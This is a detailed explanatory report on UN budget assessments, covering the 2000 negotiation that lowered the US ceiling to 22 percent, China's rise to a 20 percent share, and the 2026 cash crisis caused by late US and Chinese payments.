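- South Korea agreed to the largest increase of any country in dollar terms, spread over several years.
- Brazil told Washington in August that it could not afford to pay more. Holbrooke later credited it, with Argentina, for helping to find compromises.
- Singapore refused for a long time. At the end of one difficult meeting a Singaporean diplomat took out a press report of a trade agreement with the United States and said, "This is what matters". Singapore eventually gave up nearly all of its peacekeeping discount.
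- Russia's economy had shrunk, and its regular rate was due to fall from 1.08 percent to 0.64. It agreed to pay about 1.2 percent instead. Holbrooke said that the deal would have been impossible if Russia had taken the reduction.
- South Africa's ambassador, Dumisani Kumalo, urged other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, to stop attacking the plan and finish the negotiation. His country received a lower peacekeeping rate, which the Americans thought it deserved.

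The Fifth Committee works by consensus, a practice Washington had won in 1986, so the Americans also needed their opponents not to object. Holbrooke told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Libya, Cuba and Iraq could each have blocked the deal.

Levitte repeated on 8 December that Europe would not pay more to make up for a lower American rate. Four days later Biden visited the UN, where he insisted on the 22 percent ceiling but suggested that Congress might be flexible over peacekeeping. Aita (2000) reported in *Reformed UN Dues Scale "a Tremendous Achievement," Holbrooke Says* that Biden was speaking only for himself. His remarks showed the other members that they could safely resist the demand on peacekeeping but not the one on the ceiling. Holbrooke said that the visit helped, and the final deal followed Biden's outline closely.

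### Turner's $34 million

By December most large countries had passed their 2001 budgets on the assumption that the United States would still pay 25 percent. Even governments that accepted the new ceiling said they had set aside no money for it. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, had heard about the problem from Holbrooke about six weeks before the deadline and offered to pay the first year's $34 million himself.

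Holbrooke used the offer in the final days without saying where the money came from. He told members that if they lowered the ceiling from 1 January 2001, they would not have to bear the cost until 2002. Members then had what he called a "brutal discussion" over how to divide the money (Washington File, *Transcript*, 2000). Canada and several other countries gave up their shares to countries that needed the money more.

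The UN cannot accept a private gift as payment of a member's dues, so Turner gave the money to the State Department, which was to pass it on. The UN would bill the United States at 22 percent and credit it with Turner's money as well. Holbrooke called this "creative ambiguity" and told Helms that he did not want anyone to repeat it.

Turner's $34 million is about right for three points of the budget. The UN's two-year budget for 1998 and 1999 was $2.532 billion, and by Holbrooke's account there had been no growth since 1994. One year's budget was therefore about $1.27 billion, and three points of it about $38 million. Members pay somewhat less than the full budget because the UN first deducts its other income and the salary-tax credits. Turner's figure implies total bills of about $1.13 billion, a tenth below the budget, which is a reasonable difference for those deductions.

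### What the members agreed

The negotiators finished at about five in the morning on 22 December, after delegates had slept on the committee room floor. The Assembly adopted the results the next day without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Assembly Approves New Scale of Assessments*. Resolution 55/5 covered the regular budget, and resolution 55/235 covered peacekeeping.

In resolution 55/5 B, the UN General Assembly set the ceiling along with the discounts and limits that still apply. The same negotiation produced the averaging of three-year and six-year results. The Americans wanted a three-year period, which would have captured recent growth in countries such as China and South Korea. European governments were divided because each period helped some of them and hurt others. Holbrooke said this "tiny detail" had almost brought down the deal.

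These are the main changes in the regular scale, using the rates that Holbrooke and Global Policy Forum gave at the time:

| Member | Old rate (%) | New rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0 | 22.0 | −3.0 |
| Japan | 20.6 | 19.5 | −1.1 |
| China | 0.995 | 1.55 | +0.6 |
| Russia | 1.08 | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| European Union, all members | | | +0.3 |
| All others, by subtraction | | | +3.1 |

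The combined share of the two largest payers fell by about four percentage points. China, Russia and the European Union together took on one of those points, and the remaining members, including South Korea, took on about three. Some of this shift would have happened without a new ceiling, because newer income data raised the rates of countries that had grown quickly.

The European Union did well even though it had led the opposition. Britain, Denmark, Greece and Ireland had to pay more, but Germany's rate fell. Koschorreck (2001), in *Ted Turner als Deus ex machina*, counted the EU countries among the winners and denied that the Assembly had reformed the system at all. This seems fair for the regular scale, since the Assembly changed the ceiling and the base period but left the rest of the method much as it was.

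The Europeans had also wanted to make the lower ceiling depend on American payment. Holbrooke refused, saying that only Congress can commit American money and that no UN resolution could bind it. As a compromise, the UN General Assembly promised in resolution 55/5 C to review the position at the end of 2003 and, depending on contributions and arrears, to take measures that could include changing the ceiling. This gave members a way to reverse the cut, but they have never used it, even though the United States later fell into arrears again.

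### The peacekeeping gap

Far more money was at stake in peacekeeping. The 22 percent ceiling cost the other members about $34 million a year. Holbrooke estimated that cutting the American peacekeeping rate from 31.4 percent to 25 percent would have cost them nearly $200 million. Dozens of members would have faced increases of close to 1,000 percent in a single year, because most members had such deep discounts.

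In resolution 55/235, the UN General Assembly replaced the four groups it had used since 1973 to set states' peacekeeping contributions with the ten levels in use today. States above the world average income began to lose their discounts. Israel, South Korea, Hungary and four others gave theirs up entirely, and 29 countries accepted increases of 50 to 500 percent.

The American rate fell to about 28.1 percent in January 2001 and 27.6 percent in July. This was about 60 percent of the reduction Congress had demanded, which was not enough under the Helms-Biden law to release any money to the UN. Helms said at the January hearing that he would support releasing the money anyway. He and Biden proposed a bill, S. 248, that replaced "25 percent" in the law with "28.15 percent", just above the rate the UN was charging.

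The Senate passed the bill in February 2001 by 99 votes to 0. The House leadership then held it up for months and proposed new conditions, according to The National Interest. By early September, governments that had supported the deal felt foolish, and its opponents were congratulating themselves. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States needed the UN's help against terrorism, and the House took up the bill on 24 September. In that debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2001), Tom Lantos, a senior Democrat, said he did not feel bound by a side agreement on the International Criminal Court between the White House and Republican leaders. The bill became law in October. It released $582 million, made up of $475 million in cash and the mutual write-off.

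S. 248 changed the condition for paying old debts but kept Dole's 1994 limit on future US payments. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, had warned in January that leaving the limit in place would create new arrears and "begin the process all over again". Holbrooke agreed. Helms refused to lift the limit and told the Senate that the United States did not owe "one dime more than 25 percent".

Holbrooke assumed a peacekeeping budget of $3 billion. At a rate of 27.6 percent, the limit would leave about $77 million a year unpaid. Holbrooke expected the gap to close by itself. He told the senators that the rate would be around 25 percent by 2004, though his written statement said 2006 or 2007. The rate was still above 26 percent in 2025.

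The forecast depended on how many countries would become too rich for their discounts, which would determine how far the permanent members' surcharge fell. For a state at the ceiling to pay no more than 25 percent of peacekeeping costs, the surcharge would have to drop below 14 percent, from about 19 percent in 2025. Congress has at times raised its own limit to match the UN's rate. Whenever that limit returns to 25 percent, the United States runs up new debt even if it pays everything its own law allows.

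### Did withholding work?

Helms told the Senate that the law had used American leverage to press for reforms, "and it worked". The outcome partly supports him. The Assembly kept the ceiling at 25 percent in 1997, but in 2000 it cut the ceiling to 22 percent, the figure Congress had named. No change in the world economy explains the cut, since the United States already paid less than its share of world income. Holbrooke expected the whole deal to save at least $170 million a year. At that rate, the United States would recover the $819 million, which it owed anyway, in less than five years.

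The gain was smaller than it looks because most of the $170 million was for peacekeeping, for which the UN had been charging the United States about 31 percent and receiving 25. When the Assembly lowered the rate, it moved part of the cost from a country that was refusing to pay it to countries that would. The other members had reason to want this even apart from the old debts. In the regular budget, however, the three-point cut was a real concession.

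Nossel and Holbrooke give more credit to diplomacy. Nossel argues that the money was crucial but not enough, since the UN had operated despite American arrears for more than a decade and many governments would have preferred to hold out. She points out that members vote for their own interests, which do not always include the UN's solvency. Holbrooke said that the process was driven at the end by fear that the UN would fail to agree on a budget for the first time in its history. Both had run the campaign and had an interest in describing it as a feat of persuasion, just as Helms had an interest in crediting his law.

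Some states made real concessions. Russia accepted nearly twice the rate that the formula would have given it, and South Korea and Israel gave up discounts worth more to them than any benefit they could expect from a solvent UN. American influence also played a part. Many of the states that agreed to pay more depended on the United States for trade or security, and the Americans made sure that their defence and finance ministers heard about the matter. Japan had no equivalent of the Helms-Biden law, but it got its first reduction since joining the UN because the figures supported its case.

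The Assembly probably would not have lowered the ceiling in 2000 without the US debt. The United States had won a larger cut in 1972 without such a debt, but new members were joining then and their contributions made up the difference. In 2000 the existing members would have to make up the difference themselves, and for most of the year they said they would not. The debt gave them a reason to negotiate, and the lobbying and Turner's money made it possible for them to agree.

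The debt also gave Congress only limited leverage. Congress offered the same money in return for both demands, but other members fully met only the cheaper one, which cost them $34 million a year. They met only part of the other, which cost nearly $200 million, and relied on Congress to accept this, which it did.

Many in Congress took the deal as proof that pressure worked. In the February 2001 debate, Helms set out what he wanted next, including cuts to the UN's public information office and close scrutiny of the plan to renovate its headquarters. House leaders sought further conditions before paying the UN for meeting the earlier ones.

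## How did China's share rise from about 1 to 20 percent?

China's rate has risen in every new scale since 2000, although the method has not changed since 2001. The table shows the percentage rates the General Assembly set for the three countries that have ranked first or second among payers in that time. The top-two share is the sum of the two highest rates.

| Scale | United States | Japan | China | Top-two share |
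|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25.00 | 20.57 | 1.00 | 45.57 |
| 2001–2003 | 22.00 | 19.52 | 1.53 | 41.52 |
| 2004–2006 | 22.00 | 19.47 | 2.05 | 41.47 |
| 2007–2009 | 22.00 | 16.62 | 2.67 | 38.62 |
| 2010–2012 | 22.00 | 12.53 | 3.19 | 34.53 |
| 2013–2015 | 22.00 | 10.83 | 5.15 | 32.83 |
| 2016–2018 | 22.00 | 9.68 | 7.92 | 31.68 |
| 2019–2021 | 22.00 | 8.56 | 12.01 | 34.01 |
| 2022–2024 | 22.00 | 8.03 | 15.25 | 37.25 |
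| 2025–2027 | 22.00 | 6.93 | 20.00 | 42.00 |

Rates for 2001–2003 differed slightly from year to year, and the table uses the 2003 rates. In 2019, China overtook Japan as the second-largest payer.

### Why the rate grew faster than the economy

China's rate rose mainly because its economy grew, but the low per capita income adjustment, a discount for poorer countries, magnified the effect. When a country's economy grows faster than the world's, its share of world income rises and it also loses part of the discount.

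Let p be a country's share of world population and r its income per person as a fraction of the world average. Its share of world income is then p × r. The discount is 80 percent of the gap between r and 1, so the share left after the discount is

p × r × (0.2 + 0.8r).

Because r appears twice in the formula, the result rises much faster than income. The next table applies the formula to a country with 18 percent of the world's people, close to China's share. It leaves out debt and the limits applied at the end of the calculation. The last row uses the Committee on Contributions' example of what a state above the threshold pays towards other states' discounts.

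| Income per person (% of world average) | Share of world income (%) | Adjustment (%) | Share after adjustment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | −64 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 7.2 | −48 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 10.8 | −32 | 7.3 |
| 80 | 14.4 | −16 | 12.1 |
| Just under 100 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Just over 100 | 18.0 | +13.6 | 20.4 |

Income grows fivefold between the first row and the fifth, while the share after the adjustment grows almost fourteenfold. China began close to the first row. Its income per person was below $1,000 in 2000, compared with a threshold of $4,851 for the 2001–2003 scale, so its discount was more than 60 percent. It is now at the boundary between the last two rows.

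### Exchange rates and old data

The Committee measures income in dollars, so a stronger currency raises a country's rate even if its economy has not grown. The yuan's rise helped push up China's rate in the 2010s. A dollar bought about 8.3 yuan until 2005 and about 6.1 in 2014, so the same income in yuan was worth roughly a third more in dollars.

Exchange rates had almost no part in the latest increase in China's share. According to the United Nations report of 2024, Chinese output grew by 5.3 percent a year after inflation between 2017 and 2022, twice the world rate of 2.6 percent. Chinese prices rose by 2.4 percent a year in both yuan and dollars, so the exchange rate made no difference on average. In Japan, by contrast, output grew by 0.2 percent a year, but its value in dollars fell by 2.7 percent a year because the yen weakened.

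The income data behind countries' rates is also nearly six years old, on average, when they pay their bills for 2025 to 2027. For most of the past 25 years this delay saved China money, because it was paying on the income of a smaller economy. Some members of the Committee acknowledge that long base periods do not reflect countries whose growth is consistently above average. But the delay helps a country only while its share of world income is rising. A country whose share has fallen keeps paying for several years based on its earlier, larger share.

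### Crossing the threshold

China's rate rose by 4.75 points, or 31.1 percent, between the 2022–2024 scale and the current one. Its share of world income rose by only 10.6 percent, from 16.687 to 18.448 percent. If the rate had kept pace with income, it would now be about 16.9 percent, so growth alone explains about 1.6 points of the increase. The other 3.1 points came almost entirely from the discount.

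In the previous scale, China's discount was about 12 percent, judging by the gap between its income share and its final rate. In the current scale, the Committee's annex shows that China moved above the threshold in the three-year calculation but not in the six-year one. It therefore received a small discount in the six-year half of the scale and paid for other countries' discounts in the three-year half. China's income per person averaged $11,683 over the two calculations, and the threshold averaged $11,685. The three-year calculation must also be the one in which China reached the ceiling, because it had no discount there.

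When a state crosses the threshold, part of the increase in its share is sudden, because it must start helping to pay for other states' discounts. The Committee puts this part at 13.6 percent, but its example is correct only if the United States also helps pay. Because the United States was exempt, the actual increase was larger, at 18.4 percent for Japan.

China's position relative to the threshold has a large effect on what other states pay. By a rough estimate from the Committee's figures, states above the threshold paid about 23 percent extra in the six-year calculation, in which China did not share the extra charge, and about 13 percent extra in the three-year calculation, in which it did.

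Other countries' rates show how much the threshold matters apart from growth:

| State | Change in share of world income (%) | Change in rate (%) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +10.6 | +31.1 | Moved above in the three-year calculation |
| Russia | −0.2 | +12.2 | Moved above in the three-year calculation |
| Argentina | −16.2 | −31.8 | Moved below in the six-year calculation |
| Canada | +0.6 | −3.2 | Stayed above |
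| Germany | −3.3 | −6.9 | Stayed above |

Russia is the clearest case because its rate rose by an eighth while its share of world income hardly changed. Its income per person averaged $12,060, not far above the threshold, so Russia has a reason to want the UN to count more people in its population. Canada's rate fell even though its share of world income rose, because China and Russia had started to pay part of a cost that Canada and other rich countries used to cover without them.

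A discount for poorer countries can work without such a large jump. Until 1979 all members shared the cost of the discount, including those that received it, so a country's rate changed much less when it crossed the threshold. But some countries just below the threshold could pay more than they gained, and the Assembly moved the whole cost to the states above it. The Committee has considered returning to the earlier arrangement, and also recalculating rates every year so that increases come in smaller steps. Some members object that large changes often reflect real growth and that the six-year calculation already softens them. For China, that calculation halved the effect of crossing. In June 2025 the Committee again put off a decision, according to its United Nations page.

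### The second payer before China

The UN already depended heavily on two countries in 2000, when the United States and Japan together owed 45.6 percent of the regular budget, more than the United States and China owe now. After the ceiling fell to 22 percent, the top-two share stayed above 41 percent until 2006. It then dropped by about ten points as Japan's share of the world economy shrank, reaching its lowest level in 2016–2018. China's growth has since returned it to its level of twenty years ago. The American rate has been fixed since 2001, so all of the change since then comes from the second-largest payer's share.

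The relationship between the two largest payers has changed much more than the percentage. Japan is a treaty ally of the United States and depends on it for defence. It has no permanent seat on the Security Council, and its main complaint about the scale was that it paid more than its share of world income. China has a permanent seat and a veto, and it competes with the United States for influence in the UN.

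It is hard to say whether this makes the budget less safe. A serious quarrel between the two governments could now put 42 percent of it at risk, since each could refuse to pay for an organisation it thought the other controlled. But rivalry can also be a reason to keep paying, if a government fears its rival would gain from its absence. Payment wasn't guaranteed when the second-largest payer was a US ally either, since other members worried in 2000 that Japan might withhold money too.

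### What China says, and what it wants

China usually negotiates its rate alongside the Group of 77, with which it shares a position. In October 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) repeated that the low-income discount was not negotiable and urged the Assembly to review the 22 percent ceiling under the clause members added to the deal in 2000. The group plans to ask for a full history of how the arrears were paid, to find out whether the lower ceiling achieved its purpose.

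This position suits China's finances less than it once did. The discount raised China's rate by almost one percentage point in the current scale, which costs it about $33 million a year on the 2026 budget. China may still support the discount because most of the beneficiaries are governments whose votes it wants, or because it is so close to the threshold that it may soon qualify again.

China's status as a developing country does not affect the calculation, because the Committee looks only at income per person. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would stop seeking special treatment for developing countries at the World Trade Organization, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026). China could not give up special treatment at the UN simply by no longer calling itself a developing country.

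The higher rate also raises China's dues at other international bodies that copy the UN scale. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), for instance, told its members that it would use the new rates for 2025 and 2026. At the World Health Organization, the new scale lifted China's share of members' dues from 15 to 20 percent, the largest change for any country, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. China, which would now pay a fifth of any increase, resisted a separate plan to raise the total that members pay.

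China saves 20 cents of every dollar that the Assembly cuts from the UN's regular budget, compared with one cent in 2000. Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the Fifth Committee in June 2026 that the Secretariat should tighten its internal controls and prevent waste. In the same speech, he blamed the UN's cash crisis on the large, long-standing arrears of its biggest contributor, Xu (2026) reported for Chinese state television in *中方敦促美国缴纳联合国会费摊款* ("China urges the United States to pay its UN dues"). Others put part of the blame on China. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) names both countries in its headline, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute contrasts China's praise for multilateralism with its support for budget cuts.

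China's share of the budget also affects its claim to staff posts. For many of its professional posts, the UN sets a target range for each nationality using a formula that gives 55 percent of the weight to a member's budget share, 40 percent to membership itself and 5 percent to population. The latest rise of 4.75 points in China's share therefore added about 2.6 percent of those posts to its target, without any negotiation. The target doesn't guarantee that Chinese nationals will fill the posts, and China has pressed the issue. In a March 2023 statement to the Fifth Committee, published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, its delegation raised the geographical make-up of UN staff.

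These are ordinary demands for a large contributor to make. China has no equivalent of the Helms-Biden law, which made payment conditional on a list of changes. Neither Sun in his speech nor the Group of 77 in its statement offered money in exchange for posts or cuts. But countries often exert influence in private, so China may have asked for more than the public record shows.

### Will China reach 22 percent?

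The current method would base the 2028–2030 scale, due by the end of 2027, on two calculations, one using income from 2023 to 2025 and the other using income from 2020 to 2025. Each June the Committee updates the existing scale for information, as in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025). These updates are only a partial guide to the next scale, because they include years that it will drop and lack the most recent ones.

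The rise shown in the first table may not continue to the ceiling, because China's share of the world economy has fallen. By the World Bank's figures, that share peaked in 2021 at a little over 18 percent and was about 17 percent in 2023 and 2024. China's economy was still growing faster than the world's after inflation, but its prices were weak and the yuan had lost value against the dollar.

If China had about 17.5 percent of world income, its income per person would be close to the world average, so its rate would depend heavily on which side of the threshold it fell. The following estimates assume that the discounts and the American ceiling add about as much to other countries' rates as they do now.

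| China's share of world income (%) | Position relative to the threshold | China's rate (%) | Top-two share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | Just below in both calculations | about 18 | about 40 |
| 17.5 | Above in one | about 19.5 | about 41.5 |
| 17.5 | Above in both | about 20.5 | about 42.5 |
| 19 | Above in both | 22 (ceiling) | 44 |

The first three rows differ by about 2.5 points, or more than $80 million a year on the 2026 budget, although China's economy is the same size in all of them. Small technical choices could decide whether China receives the discount or pays for it. The Committee compares each country's income after debt with a world average before debt, which makes it slightly harder to cross the threshold. It has agreed that a world average after debt would be a possible alternative. That would lower the threshold by about 1 percent, enough to put a country in China's position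 above it.

China would need nearly 19 percent of world income to reach 22 percent in both calculations, more than it had in the data for the current scale. A stronger yuan or an upward revision of China's national accounts could raise its share to that level. But based on the figures so far, China's rate is at least as likely to fall between 2027 and 2028, which would be its first significant fall since 2000.

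If China did reach the ceiling, the combined share of the two largest payers would stop at 44 percent however fast their economies grew, and other members would have to pay the rest. Each percentage point that the ceiling cut from China's share would raise the other members' rates by about 1.8 percent on average, except for the poorest states, which have their own limits.

Japan, Germany and other countries above the threshold might also have to pay more towards the discounts. The method exempts "the ceiling Member State", in the singular, from that cost, and the Committee would have to decide whether to exempt China too. If it did, these countries' extra payment would rise from about 13 percent to about 20 percent.

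## What happens to the UN when the United States and China do not pay on time?

In the spring of 2026 the UN was short of money from both of its largest payers. The United States had paid nothing into the regular budget in 2025 and only about $160 million since, and China had paid about a third of its bill for 2026. On 7 May Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, told the Fifth Committee that the UN had enough cash to last until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*.

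The UN has had cash shortages since at least 2019. Secretary-General António Guterres blames members that pay late or not at all, particularly the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

The table shows the regular budget through the worst of the crisis. Only the last row includes peacekeeping. Unlike arrears, unpaid assessments include bills for the current year.

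| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Arrears of all members | $859 million |
| End of 2024 | Arrears of all members | $760 million |
| End of 2025 | Arrears of all members, a record | $1.57 billion |
| February 2026 | The United States makes a part payment | about $160 million |
| 30 April 2026 | Unpaid assessments of all members | $2.8 billion |
| 7 May 2026 | The UN warns that its cash will last until mid-August | |
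| 4 August 2026 | The State Department tells Congress what it will pay | $725 million |
| 2 September 2026 | The UN confirms that China has paid its 2026 bill in full | $641 million |
| 15 September 2026 | The United States pays | $725 million |
| 30 September 2026 | American debt, including peacekeeping | $4.26 billion |

The last figure is the sum of $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, both from the Congressional Research Service briefing *United Nations Issues*. UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric announced both September payments, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service and the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

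The United States paid about $885 million in February and September 2026. Its bill for the year was $767 million, according to The Star's *UN seeks clarity on when US will pay dues, and how much* (2026), so only about $118 million went towards older debt. Unless the United States pays more by the end of December, it will start 2027 with regular-budget arrears of about $1.31 billion, compared with $1.43 billion a year earlier.

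By 1 October, 143 of the 193 members had paid their regular-budget bills in full, according to the United Nations list. That month, India's delegate told the Fifth Committee that members still owed $1.46 billion in total and that one state owed over 90 percent of it, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). On 18 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, said that the American debt was affecting the UN's work, according to Sputnik's *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026).

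### Refusing, delaying and setting conditions

The United States refuses on principle to pay a small part of what the UN says it owes. These "policy-based withholdings", as it calls them, total about $153.4 million, according to *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They include $10.6 million meant for the UN Human Rights Council, which the administration accuses of bias against Israel, and money for the agency that helps Palestinian refugees. The US limit on peacekeeping payments, which dates from 1994, also adds to the debt every year.

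The missing contribution for 2025 is much larger, and its status has changed. President Trump's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year would have ended American funding for both the regular budget and peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would have been an outright refusal to pay. By February 2026, though, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, was promising a first payment within weeks. The administration now treats the rest as money the UN can earn.

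In April the administration reportedly told other governments in a document that the United States would pay a "significant" portion of its debt in 2026 if the Secretary-General changed the pension system, removed more senior posts and made other reforms. In August the State Department said that it would release the $725 million only if the UN continued to reform and cut spending, according to Dunyo IA's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026).

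Some of the American delay comes from the budget calendar and habit rather than policy. The US fiscal year starts in October, eight months after the UN's bills fall due, and the State Department has routinely paid late since the Reagan administration withheld money in the 1980s. Before 2025, the UN could usually expect much of the American money towards the end of the year.

The United States may also lose its vote in the General Assembly under Article 19, which sets the limit on debt at two years' contributions. Schaefer put the American assessments for 2026 at about $2.2 billion, including peacekeeping, so the limit should be near $4.4 billion. The UN counted more than $5 billion of American debt in late August, according to L'Orient Today. The September payments, including $102 million for peacekeeping, brought the debt slightly below the likely limit.

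This estimate is rough, and new peacekeeping bills could push the debt back over the threshold. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters in August that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 if it paid nothing beyond the $725 million. It would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council.

### Why a late payment can do as much harm

China has usually paid in full, but late. Its 2026 bill of $641 million was due on 8 February. It still owed $429 million on 30 April and finished paying in September, almost seven months after the due date. That payment did not cover its peacekeeping debt, which stood at $870 million on 30 April. In 2025, China still owed $192 million at the end of September, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*.

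Late payment does the most harm when another large contributor is also late. The UN's 2026 budget works out at about $288 million a month. Suppose it spends evenly through the year, starts with no reserves and receives every other member's contribution in time. Its cash would then last until these dates:

| Who has not paid | Share of the budget received | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | Mid-October |
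| China | 80% | Third week of October |
| Both | 58% | End of July |

In 2024 the UN borrowed $607 million from its three reserves, enough to cover about two months of spending. With the same amount available, it could operate until mid-December if the United States did not pay, but only until the start of October if neither country paid. Even if China eventually pays in full, the UN may therefore be unable to pay its staff because the reserves could run out before the money arrives.

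The actual dates in 2026 were close to these. On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the organization had no cash beyond August. He promised to hold September's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The $429 million from China equalled about six weeks of spending. According to a Russian report, Ramanathan also warned that the UN would be nearly out of money by the end of December even if both countries paid on time.

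Unpredictable payments make planning harder too. In 2025 the UN collected $160 million less than it expected by the end of June, then $185 million more than it expected by the end of September. Managers cannot safely hire people or sign contracts in the spring by counting on money that may come in the autumn. Money that does come may arrive too late to spend as planned. In December 2024 the UN received large payments just before the year ended and used them to repay two of its three internal loans.

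The United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* reports that China's delegate pointed to his country's record of paying in full at a Fifth Committee debate in May 2026. That is broadly correct for the regular budget, but it omits when China pays. Britain's delegate said that her government pays within 30 days of getting the bill. If China did the same, it would pay no more over the year, and the UN would be much better protected against late American payments.

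### How missing cash became cuts

The UN first dealt with the shortages by spending less than its budget allowed. It had stayed within its normal reserves in 2022 and barely did in 2023, but it started 2024 with only $67 million in reserves. Officials calculated that carrying out the whole budget would lead to a default by August, so they set out to save about $350 million. The UN still had to borrow $250 million to pay salaries in September, another $226.9 million in October, and $130 million in November from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals.

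In 2025 officials raised the savings target from $400 million to about $600 million when they saw how little money was likely to arrive. The UN limited hiring, left posts empty and put off activities. These measures were temporary, since the Assembly had approved the work and the jobs, and members could have restored them by paying.

The 2026 budget made some of the cuts permanent. In October 2025 Guterres cut his request from $3.715 billion to $3.238 billion and warned that the UN faced a "race to bankruptcy" (Global Issues, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). According to the United Nations, he aimed the cuts at the larger departments and at administration, for example by having one team run the UN's payroll worldwide. The Assembly settled on $3.45 billion and abolished about 2,900 posts, almost a fifth of the total.

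Sources differ on the size of this cut. The Congressional Research Service gives 15 percent, the figure Guterres proposed. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the approved budget was $270 million lower than the 2025 budget. That is a fall of about 7 percent.

The cuts did not affect all of the UN's work equally. The UN human rights office gets about 40 percent of its money from the regular budget, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and more than 40 countries complained in December 2025 that the cuts fell too heavily on human rights. The UN also owed about $483 million to countries that had lent equipment to its peacekeeping missions. Many of these are developing countries, which were in effect lending the UN money while one of the richest countries did not pay.

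A smaller budget also does little to close a gap caused by unpaid bills. When the Assembly cuts $270 million from the budget, the UN bills the United States $59 million less and China $54 million less, but it also collects about $157 million less from everyone else. If the two largest payers still do not pay, 42 percent of the budget is still missing. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, argues that the cuts address only the spending side of the accounts.

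### Giving back money that never arrived

An accounting rule about 75 years old made the shortage worse. If the UN spent less than its budget, it had to deduct the difference from members' later bills, even when it had underspent only because members had not paid. The members that had caused the shortage still got their share of the deduction.

Suppose the UN has a budget of $100 a year, and a member that owes 22 percent of the total bill each year never pays. In the first year the UN collects and spends $78. Under the old rule it counts the missing $22 as unspent and deducts it from the next year's bills, so it asks members for only $78. The others pay their 78 percent of that, about $61. This is $39 short of the budget, so the UN counts $39 as unspent and asks for only $61 in the third year.

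| Year | Cash if a 22% payer does not pay ($) | Cash if members owing 42% do not pay ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 58 |
| 2 | 61 | 34 |
| 3 | 47 | 20 |

If the UN returned only money it had received, its cash would stay at $78 or $58 every year. The real decline was slower than in the table, because the UN gave the credits about two years later and the United States paid some of its debt. Still, without a change, the UN would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). It would also have had to return $225 million from peacekeeping in July 2026 and $900 million a year later. Ramanathan said this could have left peacekeeping with 60 or 65 percent of its original budget, according to a United Nations transcript.

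On 30 June 2026 the Fifth Committee agreed by consensus that, for a trial period of four years, the UN would now return unspent money only when it has the cash to back it. Ramanathan expected this to lower the amount the UN had to return over the following year from $1.5 billion to about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. The General Assembly approved the change without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*.

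Most of the extra cash comes from members that pay their bills. In the example above, the old rule would have cut the other members' second-year bills by about $17, which they must pay under the new rule. They accepted this so that the UN could keep operating. The non-payer also loses its reduction, but this matters little to a government that doesn't intend to pay.

The change won wide support, although members had put off the same question the year before. The Group of 77 and China had proposed a trial, and Japan's delegate called the old practice "Kafkaesque". Britain had warned that a badly designed change might weaken the incentive to pay on time. The trial should provide some evidence on whether this change does so, but the new rule does not bring in any unpaid money. The day after the Assembly adopted the rule, Ramanathan gave his warning about running out of cash.

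### The case for withholding, and the replies

Supporters of the American position complain, as Shultz did in the 1980s and Schaefer did to Congress in 2026, that the United States pays the most but has only one vote. If a government cannot win a budget vote, withholding money may be the only way to make other members take its views seriously. The administration also argues that the UN has strayed from its main purpose of keeping the peace, and that American taxpayers should support only organisations that serve American interests.

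Some members of Congress argue instead that the United States would win support for its reforms more easily if it paid its bills, and that withdrawal leaves room for China and Russia. Ambassador Vernon Walters gave Congress the same warning in 1988.

The Group of 77 says that the country with most of the debt has "the capacity to pay". China's delegate said in May that governments must not pay "with strings attached". China has also joined several developing countries in saying that reform should mean more than cutting budgets and staff. The European Union, whose members together pay more than the United States, called payment a legal duty and objected that governments that pay on time were bearing the cost for those that do not.

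In January 2026, Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless members paid in full or changed the financial rules, according to Newsday. Members changed one of the rules five months later, but the largest debt remained.

The critics have the better legal argument, since the Charter does not allow a member to make its assessed contribution depend on policy. The complaint that a large payer gets only one vote is a reason to change the voting rules or the scale, and it applies equally to China, which pays almost as large a share. But the legal argument does not settle whether withholding works.

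### What has withholding bought?

The administration's stated priorities can be compared with what the UN had done by the autumn of 2026:

| American demand | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer UN programmes and staff | The Assembly cut the 2026 budget by $270 million and abolished about 2,900 posts |
| Smaller or fewer peacekeeping missions | The Assembly cut the 2026–27 peacekeeping budget by 10 percent, to $5.1 billion |
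| Lower staff pay and benefits | Still on the American list in September 2026 |
| Changes to the pension fund | Still on the American list in September 2026 |
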